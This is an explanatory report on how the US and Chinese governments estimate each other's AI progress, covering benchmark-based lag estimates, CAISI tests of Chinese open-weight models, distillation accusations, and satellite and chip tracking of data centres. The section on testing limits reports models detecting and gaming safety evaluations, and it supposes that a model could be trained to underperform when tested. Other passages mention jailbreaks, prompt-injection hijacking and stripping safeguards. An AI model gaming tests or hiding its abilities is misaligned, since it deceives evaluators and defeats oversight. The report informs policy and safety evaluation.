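# How governments find out about each other's AI development: diplomacy, intelligence and verification

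## What governments want to know about a rival's AI, and what hides it

Governments follow each other's AI development for much the same reasons they follow each other's weapons programmes. A rival's progress may shift military or economic power, and a rival's accident may spread beyond its borders. Most of this attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the United States and China, whose companies lead in building them. A government can learn about foreign models by running those that companies have released, watching data centres from outside, spying, talking with the other side's officials and scientists, and, in principle, sending inspectors under an agreement. Visibility is how accurately a government can know the state of another's AI development by any of these routes.

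In late 2026 AI progress was so hard to observe from outside that well-informed people disagreed about basic facts, including how far China trailed the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and received classified briefings, concluded in November that Washington could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas of national security, especially cybersecurity. A week later Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis for the site Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind. President Trump had said earlier in the year that "we're beating China by a lot". Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, presented that remark alongside reporting that China had closed more of the gap, and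 faster, than intelligence agencies anticipated. The Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A lag in months can't be converted into a difference in performance, and a country can be nearly level in hacking while trailing elsewhere. The sources also have interests of their own. The committee wanted Congress to act, and a state newspaper's figure is a public message as well as an estimate, so it may differ from what Chinese officials tell their leaders. Both governments still have to base policy on estimates like these. The US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company then shut off access for everyone. According to press reports the committee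 cites, Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what shows from outside

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reduces the ingredients of AI development to three: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and computing hardware, all of which depend on skilled people. A developer starts by buying or renting specialised chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. The chips go into data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. When Harack and colleagues wrote, creating the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Meanwhile, staff gather text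 and other data, and researchers work out how to train models on it.

During training, the chips repeatedly adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well on the data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, and the finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer then adjusts the model's behaviour in a shorter round of training called fine-tuning, and tests it for abilities and dangers. Finally, the company decides whether to sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers, publish the weights for anyone to download (which makes it an open-weight model), or reserve the model for its own staff.

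The early steps leave the clearest traces. Chips pass through sellers and shippers, data centres show up in satellite images, and power stations and substations are hard to disguise. Once a data centre is running, its activity is harder to identify. The same chips might be training a new frontier model or answering customers' questions with an old one, and Harack and colleagues note that even someone with substantial access to data on hardware use would struggle to tell these workloads apart reliably. Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres, as Google did with a version of its Gemini model, so no single site has to stand out. Data and algorithms are files and ideas, so outsiders see them only if somebody publishes or leaks them. Testing leaves even less evidence, since it runs on the same machines and the company may not release the resulting document. Outsiders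 can then learn a good deal at once when the model is released.

### Five things to find out

Finding out how far along a rival is in AI means answering at least five separate questions, and a government may have a good answer to one and almost none to another.

Governments can most easily learn about a rival's resources: its chips, electricity, buildings, money and, less easily, people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board favours monitoring computing power because it is physical, measurable and controlled by few actors. Data centres take a long time to build and do not move, so a year-old estimate is still useful. But resources are only loosely tied to results. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, and a developer may rent capacity in a third country, which a count of facilities in the rival's own territory would miss.

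Governments can observe the current capabilities of a rival's released models, but can see very little of what its unreleased models can do. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparably simple way to prove that it lacks one. Assessments of capability also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, an American developer judged the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Five months earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release.

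A rival's intentions for its models are even harder to discover, although some are published. China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committee interprets this as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. *China is running multiple AI races*, from Brookings, describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. People therefore disagree about the policy's purpose even though its text is public. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, September 2026) reported that both governments had expressed concern about those risks, but such statements don't reveal what either would give up to reduce them. Harack and colleagues exclude declarations of intent from their study because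 nobody can verify a claim about a state of mind. Intentions may also change within an afternoon after years of stability, as users of Fable 5 discovered.

Governments also want to know how well a rival controls its own models and protects their weights from theft. Anyone can test an open-weight model for weaknesses, and the House committee reports that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's. If a developer keeps a model in-house, only insiders know its weaknesses. How long such knowledge stays useful depends on the weakness. A company can close a hole in its network overnight, making a spy's knowledge of it useless. But knowing that a rival has no reliable method for controlling very capable models would stay useful until somebody solved that research problem.

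Incidents are single events, such as a theft of weights or a model breaking out of a test. Whether outsiders notice one depends mostly on whether it affects them. South Korea noticed when intruders breached several of its largest banks within days in September and October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used a Chinese-developed hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so knowing which tool was used does little to identify the attacker. An incident that stays inside a laboratory may never become known outside it. News of an incident loses most of its value as a warning within hours or days, but it remains useful for much longer as evidence of how carefully a developer works.

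### Why a missile is easier to watch

Arms control developed around objects that governments could count. Harack and colleagues point out that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because nobody thought a state could hide a naval build-up. Missiles were harder to count, but they were still physical objects. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps contrasts nuclear systems, which were visible and countable, with code, which can be copied, concealed or disclosed selectively.

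The plainest difference between an AI model and a missile is that the model can be copied. A state that destroys a missile has one fewer, but a model's weights can be stored in ten places, and deleting nine copies in front of witnesses does not prove that the tenth is gone. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the problem with the Huawei equipment that American phone carriers had to remove at public expense. A technician can find and remove a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin.

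The second difficulty is that civilian and military AI run on the same hardware and often use the same models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for Kreps and colleagues, contrast this with long-range rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed military missiles and civilian space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos in remote places, while the launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel, so an observer could tell them apart. A data centre that serves an army looks much like one that serves a bank. Vaynman and Volpe add that an inspector who examined an AI model closely enough to know its uses might also learn a great deal about the host's army and economy, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's conventional forces. For this reason they consider AI nearly impossible to bring under traditional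 arms control. But they say governments could deliberately make military AI distinguishable, for instance by running it on separate networks with distinct hardware.

AI also differs from missiles in who owns it. Governments owned their missiles and knew how many they had, but private companies do most frontier AI work, on schedules and for motives that may differ from the state's. Kreps worries that a rival will mistake a commercial decision for a national one. A government may not even know how AI is used in its own country. To learn how far American businesses rely on Chinese models, the House committee had to request documents from firms including Airbnb and DoorDash, and still found much of the use hard to track. But companies also advertise their work by publishing test scores and selling access to their products, unlike missile programmes. In 2025, Vaynman and Volpe assumed that these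 commercial incentives would keep major breakthroughs fairly visible to other companies and governments.

That assumption now looks doubtful, because the leading American companies hold models they have not released. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared stronger than its best released one. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. The gap was modest then. Anthropic described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. By November, unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI were being described as far more powerful than the public ones by more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees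 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Employees were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models permanently unreleased.

The November account relies on unnamed sources, and "far more powerful" does not specify by how much. But some evidence of what unreleased models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A foreign analyst can infer from such events the minimum that the hidden models can do. Their full capabilities are unknown, possibly even to the developers. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its risk assessment for Model 2 than before, because its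 most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

News of the gap between AI companies' internal and released models crosses borders easily. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published a detailed summary of the story, *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), 44 minutes after it appeared in Washington. Beijing therefore knows that the gap exists, but it can learn no more about its size from the press than American readers can. Washington has less information about China's unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese quite possibly have very good models in private, and called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. He was guessing, but nothing in the public record rules it out.

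Estimating the American lead in months by comparing released models gives too low a figure if American companies hold back their best work and Chinese companies publish theirs, and too high a figure if it is mostly Chinese companies that hold work back.

### Watching and checking

In ordinary speech, people use four words for finding things out interchangeably, but an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose one country announces that a new data centre holds 20,000 AI chips and promises a rival that it will not add more.

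Transparency is visibility that the observed state chooses to grant. The announcement is an example, though it may be false. Monitoring means collecting information about an activity, with or without the other side's consent. The rival does this when it photographs the site by satellite every week and estimates how much power it draws. Satellites and other methods that need no access from the observed state are called national technical means. Intelligence is information that a government gathers, largely in secret, and assesses for its own use. The rival's agencies produce it when they recruit an engineer who works at the site, combine the engineer's account with the photographs, and tell their own leaders what they think the site is for. Verification means judging whether a claim or commitment holds, so it requires one to check against. Here, that means comparing what the monitoring has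 found with the promised figure of 20,000.

Harack and colleagues use "verification" for the whole range of methods, including satellites and espionage. The narrower sense, checking specific statements, is worth keeping because a government can watch a site for years without being able to check any statement about it.

If a country declares 20,000 chips and inspectors find all of them, they have confirmed its declaration, the formal statement of what a state has or does, but they have not shown that it has no second site. Undeclared facilities are a persistent problem for verification because absence is hard to prove, which is also why a state cannot easily show that it lacks a capability. Harack and colleagues offer a partial solution. Computing power is finite, so the more of a country's known chips inspectors can account for, the fewer are left for secret work. This method fails if the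 country also makes chips in secret, and accounting for every chip requires access to sites that armies and companies would rather keep closed.

### Two ways of being wrong

A government that cannot see a rival's AI progress clearly can end up racing to close a lead that the rival does not have. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the underlying mechanism as the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another, which responds in kind. In a collection of essays by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that uncertainty drives this more than capability does. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Even if an AI-assisted first strike that disarms a nuclear power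 is technically fanciful, the fear that a rival is close to one could provoke an attack. Miles Brundage also notes in the collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did so. If these clauses remain in force, a false report about a competitor could be enough to weaken real protections.

The opposite mistake is to miss a lead that exists. This worries the House Homeland Security Committee, which recalls that Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012 and years later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. If banks and power companies expect to have six months before attackers can match the best American hacking models, and the real figure is close to zero, their defences will be late. A Chinese planner can make the same mistake by judging American industry by the models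 on sale, when American companies may already use better ones for their own work.

Scholars disagree about how dangerous this uncertainty is. Vaynman and Volpe think it may restrain a state that is ahead, since a government unsure how large its lead is, or how long it will last, has less reason to gamble on it. This seems right for the leading state, but it has little bearing on a state that is behind, or thinks it is, and Kreps's argument applies most strongly to that state. Her remedy is fast progress that rivals can observe. Brundage objects that speed makes companies cut corners. The remedy also depends on rivals seeing certain signs, which Kreps and colleagues say include published test results and the scale of training. A company that keeps its best model in-house can withhold the test results, leaving foreign governments to judge its progress from its chips and electricity use.

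## What released models reveal

The easiest way for a government to study a rival's AI is to use it. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American officials can download them and experiment for as long as they like without permission. When a company only sells access, they can still send the model questions as customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, does this work for the US government. Since September 2025 it has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

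### Taking a foreign model apart

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the agency tested it. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the test questions never reached Z.ai. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published, and reproduced the company's scores. It also compared GLM-5.2 with other models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with checkable answers. The table gives the scores on four of them, in percent. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model.

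| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for the Chrome browser's V8 engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

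GLM-5.2 keeps up with the American models on exam questions but falls far behind on long practical jobs. The leading models all score above 90 on the exam questions, which therefore barely distinguish them any more. PortBench is more informative, partly because CAISI wrote it and has not published it, so developers are unlikely to have trained on its problems. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own. Outsiders cannot repeat a private test, however, so they have to trust an agency whose government is one of the competitors.

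CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. It never refused when CAISI had it build exploits as an agent, working step by step with software tools. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. It did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working. None of the published attacks succeeded. These findings can help a company decide whether to install the model, but they are a weaker guide to what a hostile user could do, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

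Testers can also ask models about politics. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it listed censorship among the risks, alongside poor security. Results a year later were more mixed. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed documented areas of abuse. Results like this show foreign governments how strictly China's content rules bind its developers in practice, which is hard to tell from the rules themselves.

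Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published joint results within a week of the announcement. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent, so differences of a few points may reflect only how the testers set up the model. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models in the comparison achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

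The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the goal, so the result shows that the model can break into small, badly defended systems by itself once somebody gives it a way in. Chinese open-weight models have improved since. The House Homeland Security Committee reported in November that NIST had identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released.

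The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests in CAISI's evaluation, and argued that "good enough" performance at a low price might win more customers than the best performance at a high one. CAISI's rankings are also a poor guide to what each model's customers get. TechInformed pointed out that in the Kimi K3 evaluation, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which the public versions keep on. This is right for measuring the most a model can do, but it makes the American products look more useful to a hacker than they are.

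Many developers publish a technical paper with the weights, and outsiders can use the two to estimate the training compute. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) that the model uses for each token, or fragment of text, and then by the number of tokens in its training data. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, and Alibaba reported training it on about 36 trillion tokens. That gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Epoch AI rates its estimates for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as "confident". It gives no estimate for most of the recent closed American models in the same data, and it rates its estimate for GPT-5 as "speculative".

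An analyst can estimate the cost of a model's final training run from its compute by working out how many chip-hours the run needed and multiplying by a rental price. This estimate leaves out failed experiments, salaries and data, so it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to develop an equivalent model.

### How many months behind?

Newspapers usually express the difference between American and Chinese AI as a lag in months. To calculate the lag, an analyst takes the best Chinese model, finds the American model that performed about as well on a test, and counts the months between their releases. The result depends heavily on which test the analyst uses.

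| Model | Mathematics test | Exploit test |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model, January | 95 | 20 |
| Best American model, April | 97 | 40 |
| Best American model, July | 98 | 60 |
| Best Chinese model, July | 97 | 20 |

The Chinese model is three months behind in mathematics and six months behind in building exploits. Averaging the two scores puts it just above the American model of January, which makes it nearly six months behind. A newspaper that looked only at the mathematics test could truthfully report a gap of about 1 percent. Percentage gaps, such as the 2.7 percent that Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tests were.

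UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a four-month-old American model on narrow hacking tasks and a seven-month-old one on long attacks. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

CAISI deals with the problem by combining many tests, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Its overall ranking uses results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, raising an even chance to about 91 percent.

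By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. It was about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. That spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

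Epoch AI has the longest series. Its Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks in a similar way, and in January 2026 Epoch AI used it to estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. For each day, it measured how long ago the leading American model had last scored at or below the best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model overtook GPT-4. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This comparison sorts models by access instead of country, but nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and leading American ones do not.

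Credible estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can differ widely, as Kimi K3 shows. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. The analyst also extended the trend to forecast when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026, and got March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. "Five months behind" and "eleven months behind" can therefore both be fair descriptions of the same model in the same week. The first measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the second forecasts when the follower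 will reach the leader's present position.

Governments usually need a forecast of the lag for planning, but forecasts are much less certain than estimates of the lag so far. For released models in mid-2026, those estimates mostly fall between four and eight months overall, with smaller gaps on exam questions. Officials who need a number would do better to ask for the lag on the task they worry about.

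### Distillation

Chinese models may stay close to American ones partly because Chinese developers distill American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, keeps the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models, for instance to make a cheap version of an expensive one. A company that distills a competitor's model gains much of what that model can do without seeing its weights.

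It also makes the copy harder to judge. Suppose a Chinese model equals an American model from six months before. Its developer may know how to build such a model alone, or may have relied on good access to the American one. Benchmark scores would look the same in both cases, but the outlook would be very different if the American company managed to cut off access.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies said the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". According to CyberInsider, they alleged that the campaigns had involved millions of requests and billions of tokens since at least late 2024, had targeted models from Anthropic,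 OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had likely taken place with the Chinese government's awareness. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which models each firm had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

The companies had made similar accusations earlier. The think tank CNAS (2026) recounted in June that Anthropic had alleged such a campaign by MiniMax, among others. A company can collect evidence of a campaign from its own servers by finding groups of accounts that send suspiciously similar questions and tracing who controls them. Other evidence comes from the finished models. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios'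 request for comment. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because models can sound alike when they are trained on much the same public text, which now includes plenty of AI output.

China has responded publicly in general terms. When the White House and the State Department made their accusations in the spring, the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied them and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported. The denial came months before the September advisory, so it does not address the advisory's specific claims about who targeted which model.

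The server records can show that extraction took place, but not how much it helped. The House committee made the strongest claim, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The quantities in the advisory give some reason to doubt this. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the tens of trillions in a full training run, so most of what these models learned came from elsewhere. The extracted text could still matter a great deal in fine-tuning, where developers use far less text and its quality matters more.

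scaling01 calculated that the Chinese developers' scores had risen faster than the American ones since about autumn 2025, despite fewer chips, and counted distillation as one possible cause. Others were that following is easier than leading, that developers can train specifically for well-known public tests, and that the calculation covered only the two fastest-growing Chinese developers. Time may settle some of this. Ahmed counted a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that might widen the gap. If the gap does widen after American companies block the accounts, that will be the best evidence so far that the copying mattered, although export controls on chips are tightening the same screw and will make the two effects hard to separate.

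### What testing misses

Outsiders cannot test the models that companies keep in-house, and developers choose when to release the rest. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A lag measured from announcement dates can therefore be off by a month or more.

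Testing takes time as well. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment a month after the model came out, and anyone could have been using the model in the meantime. A CNAS report, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), called for the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major release. The quick study of Kimi K3 suggests that assessments done that fast would be less thorough. Its testers ran only a selection of hacking tests and based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark.

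Models can also do worse in a test than they would in real use. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI also limited how much text the models could produce on each task, and it did not test versions with their built-in refusals removed. An attacker who spent more and removed the refusals might get better performance from the same weights, so CAISI's scores are best read as a minimum.

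More troublingly, a model may recognise the test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. In one case V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost none of this a few months earlier and were now close to American ones in this respect. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. In principle, a developer could also hide a model's skills by training it to fail at dangerous tasks whenever the setting looks like an evaluation. Neo Research's finding is about safety tests and does not show that anyone has done this.

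### Chinese weights and American safety reports

The two countries' companies reveal almost opposite things. Chinese developers often publish the model but say very little about its safety. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. It found safety test results for only 31 of them, and for nine of those the results were available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. But because the weights were public, CAISI could test how GLM-5.2 handled hacking and biology requests, on which Z.ai had reported nothing.

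The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private but publish long safety reports. These contain information that nobody could get by downloading a model, such as what a company has found in models it hasn't released, or the date Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. A Chinese official who reads them learns something about the company's internal timetable and what worries its researchers, but cannot check much of it. Chinese testers can at most query the public version of an American model with its safeguards on, and they can't do even that with a model like Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with the outer safeguards off. As far as released models go, the US government can therefore see both countries' work more clearly than the Chinese government can.

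Chinese developers show small signs of moving towards the American practice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks and let vetted security partners examine the model before releasing the weights. More such reports would help outsiders, but they would be a poor substitute for the weights. If Beijing restricts foreign access to its most advanced models, as it has reportedly considered, CAISI could at best query them as a customer. Estimates of their training compute would then become as speculative as the one for GPT-5.

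## Counting chips, power and buildings from outside

When a company keeps its best model to itself, outsiders can still look at the data centre where it trained the model. A large data centre can cover dozens of football fields, gives off a lot of heat and needs a substation, and its owner has to obtain the chips. A rival government can use these traces to estimate how much computing power a country has.

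### Buildings, heat and power lines

The search usually starts with a news story or building permit that names a town, and an analyst then looks for the site in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public map of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Chinese substations can be harder to recognise because they are often inside a plain rectangular building with only the cables showing.

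The cooling equipment is the most useful of these, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate how much heat the equipment could remove. They then subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, the power available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure.

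The method depends on recognising the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Small details show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where the evidence included cars parked out front and coloured smears on the fans, which moving blades leave in satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes another site, where snow lay in some of the chillers' fan openings in December 2025. Warm air would have melted it, so those chillers were probably idle.

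Infrared images show heat directly. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, released one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that was sharp enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin machines give off heat much as AI chips do, so an analyst with only the thermal image could not have told which the site held.

Analysts can also use images to check what companies say about their progress. Khazna, which is building a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with a photograph from earlier that month showing unfinished foundations. The steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August, although Khazna may have meant something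 else by its announcement.

Observers can make a separate estimate of how much power a site could draw by identifying its substations, transmission lines and gas turbines. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from the size of a third that it could supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's later announcement. Epoch AI's estimates for the site were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Permits were a poor guide to the number of turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15.

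A site also uses less power than its capacity. Epoch AI puts average use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The grid operator's records would show the true figure, but Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a foreign government would probably have to get them by espionage. Even perfect records would not show what the electricity was used for. Scher and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that aluminium smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts of power. Photographs of the building can usually rule those out, but a bitcoin mine is harder to exclude.

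### Following the chips and the money

Customs records list chip shipments, from which analysts infer where the chips ended up. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more high-performance chips than their known data centres could use. The excess might point to an undeclared facility, or to a reseller about to ship the chips elsewhere. Customs records don't cover chips a country makes for itself.

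Sales records can identify a chip's buyer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data attribute another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies or to owners the researchers couldn't identify. These totals are estimates. Epoch AI worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, since a company can put them in any of its buildings or in somebody else's.

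For chips made in China, analysts look further up the supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates output of Huawei's Ascend AI chips from how many silicon wafers the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can process, plus a stockpile of parts from TSMC. It forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. But counting wafers alone would give far too high a figure, because a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to make. Epoch AI therefore estimated Huawei's output from its memory supply. It calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

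Imports could quickly make an estimate based on domestic production too low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

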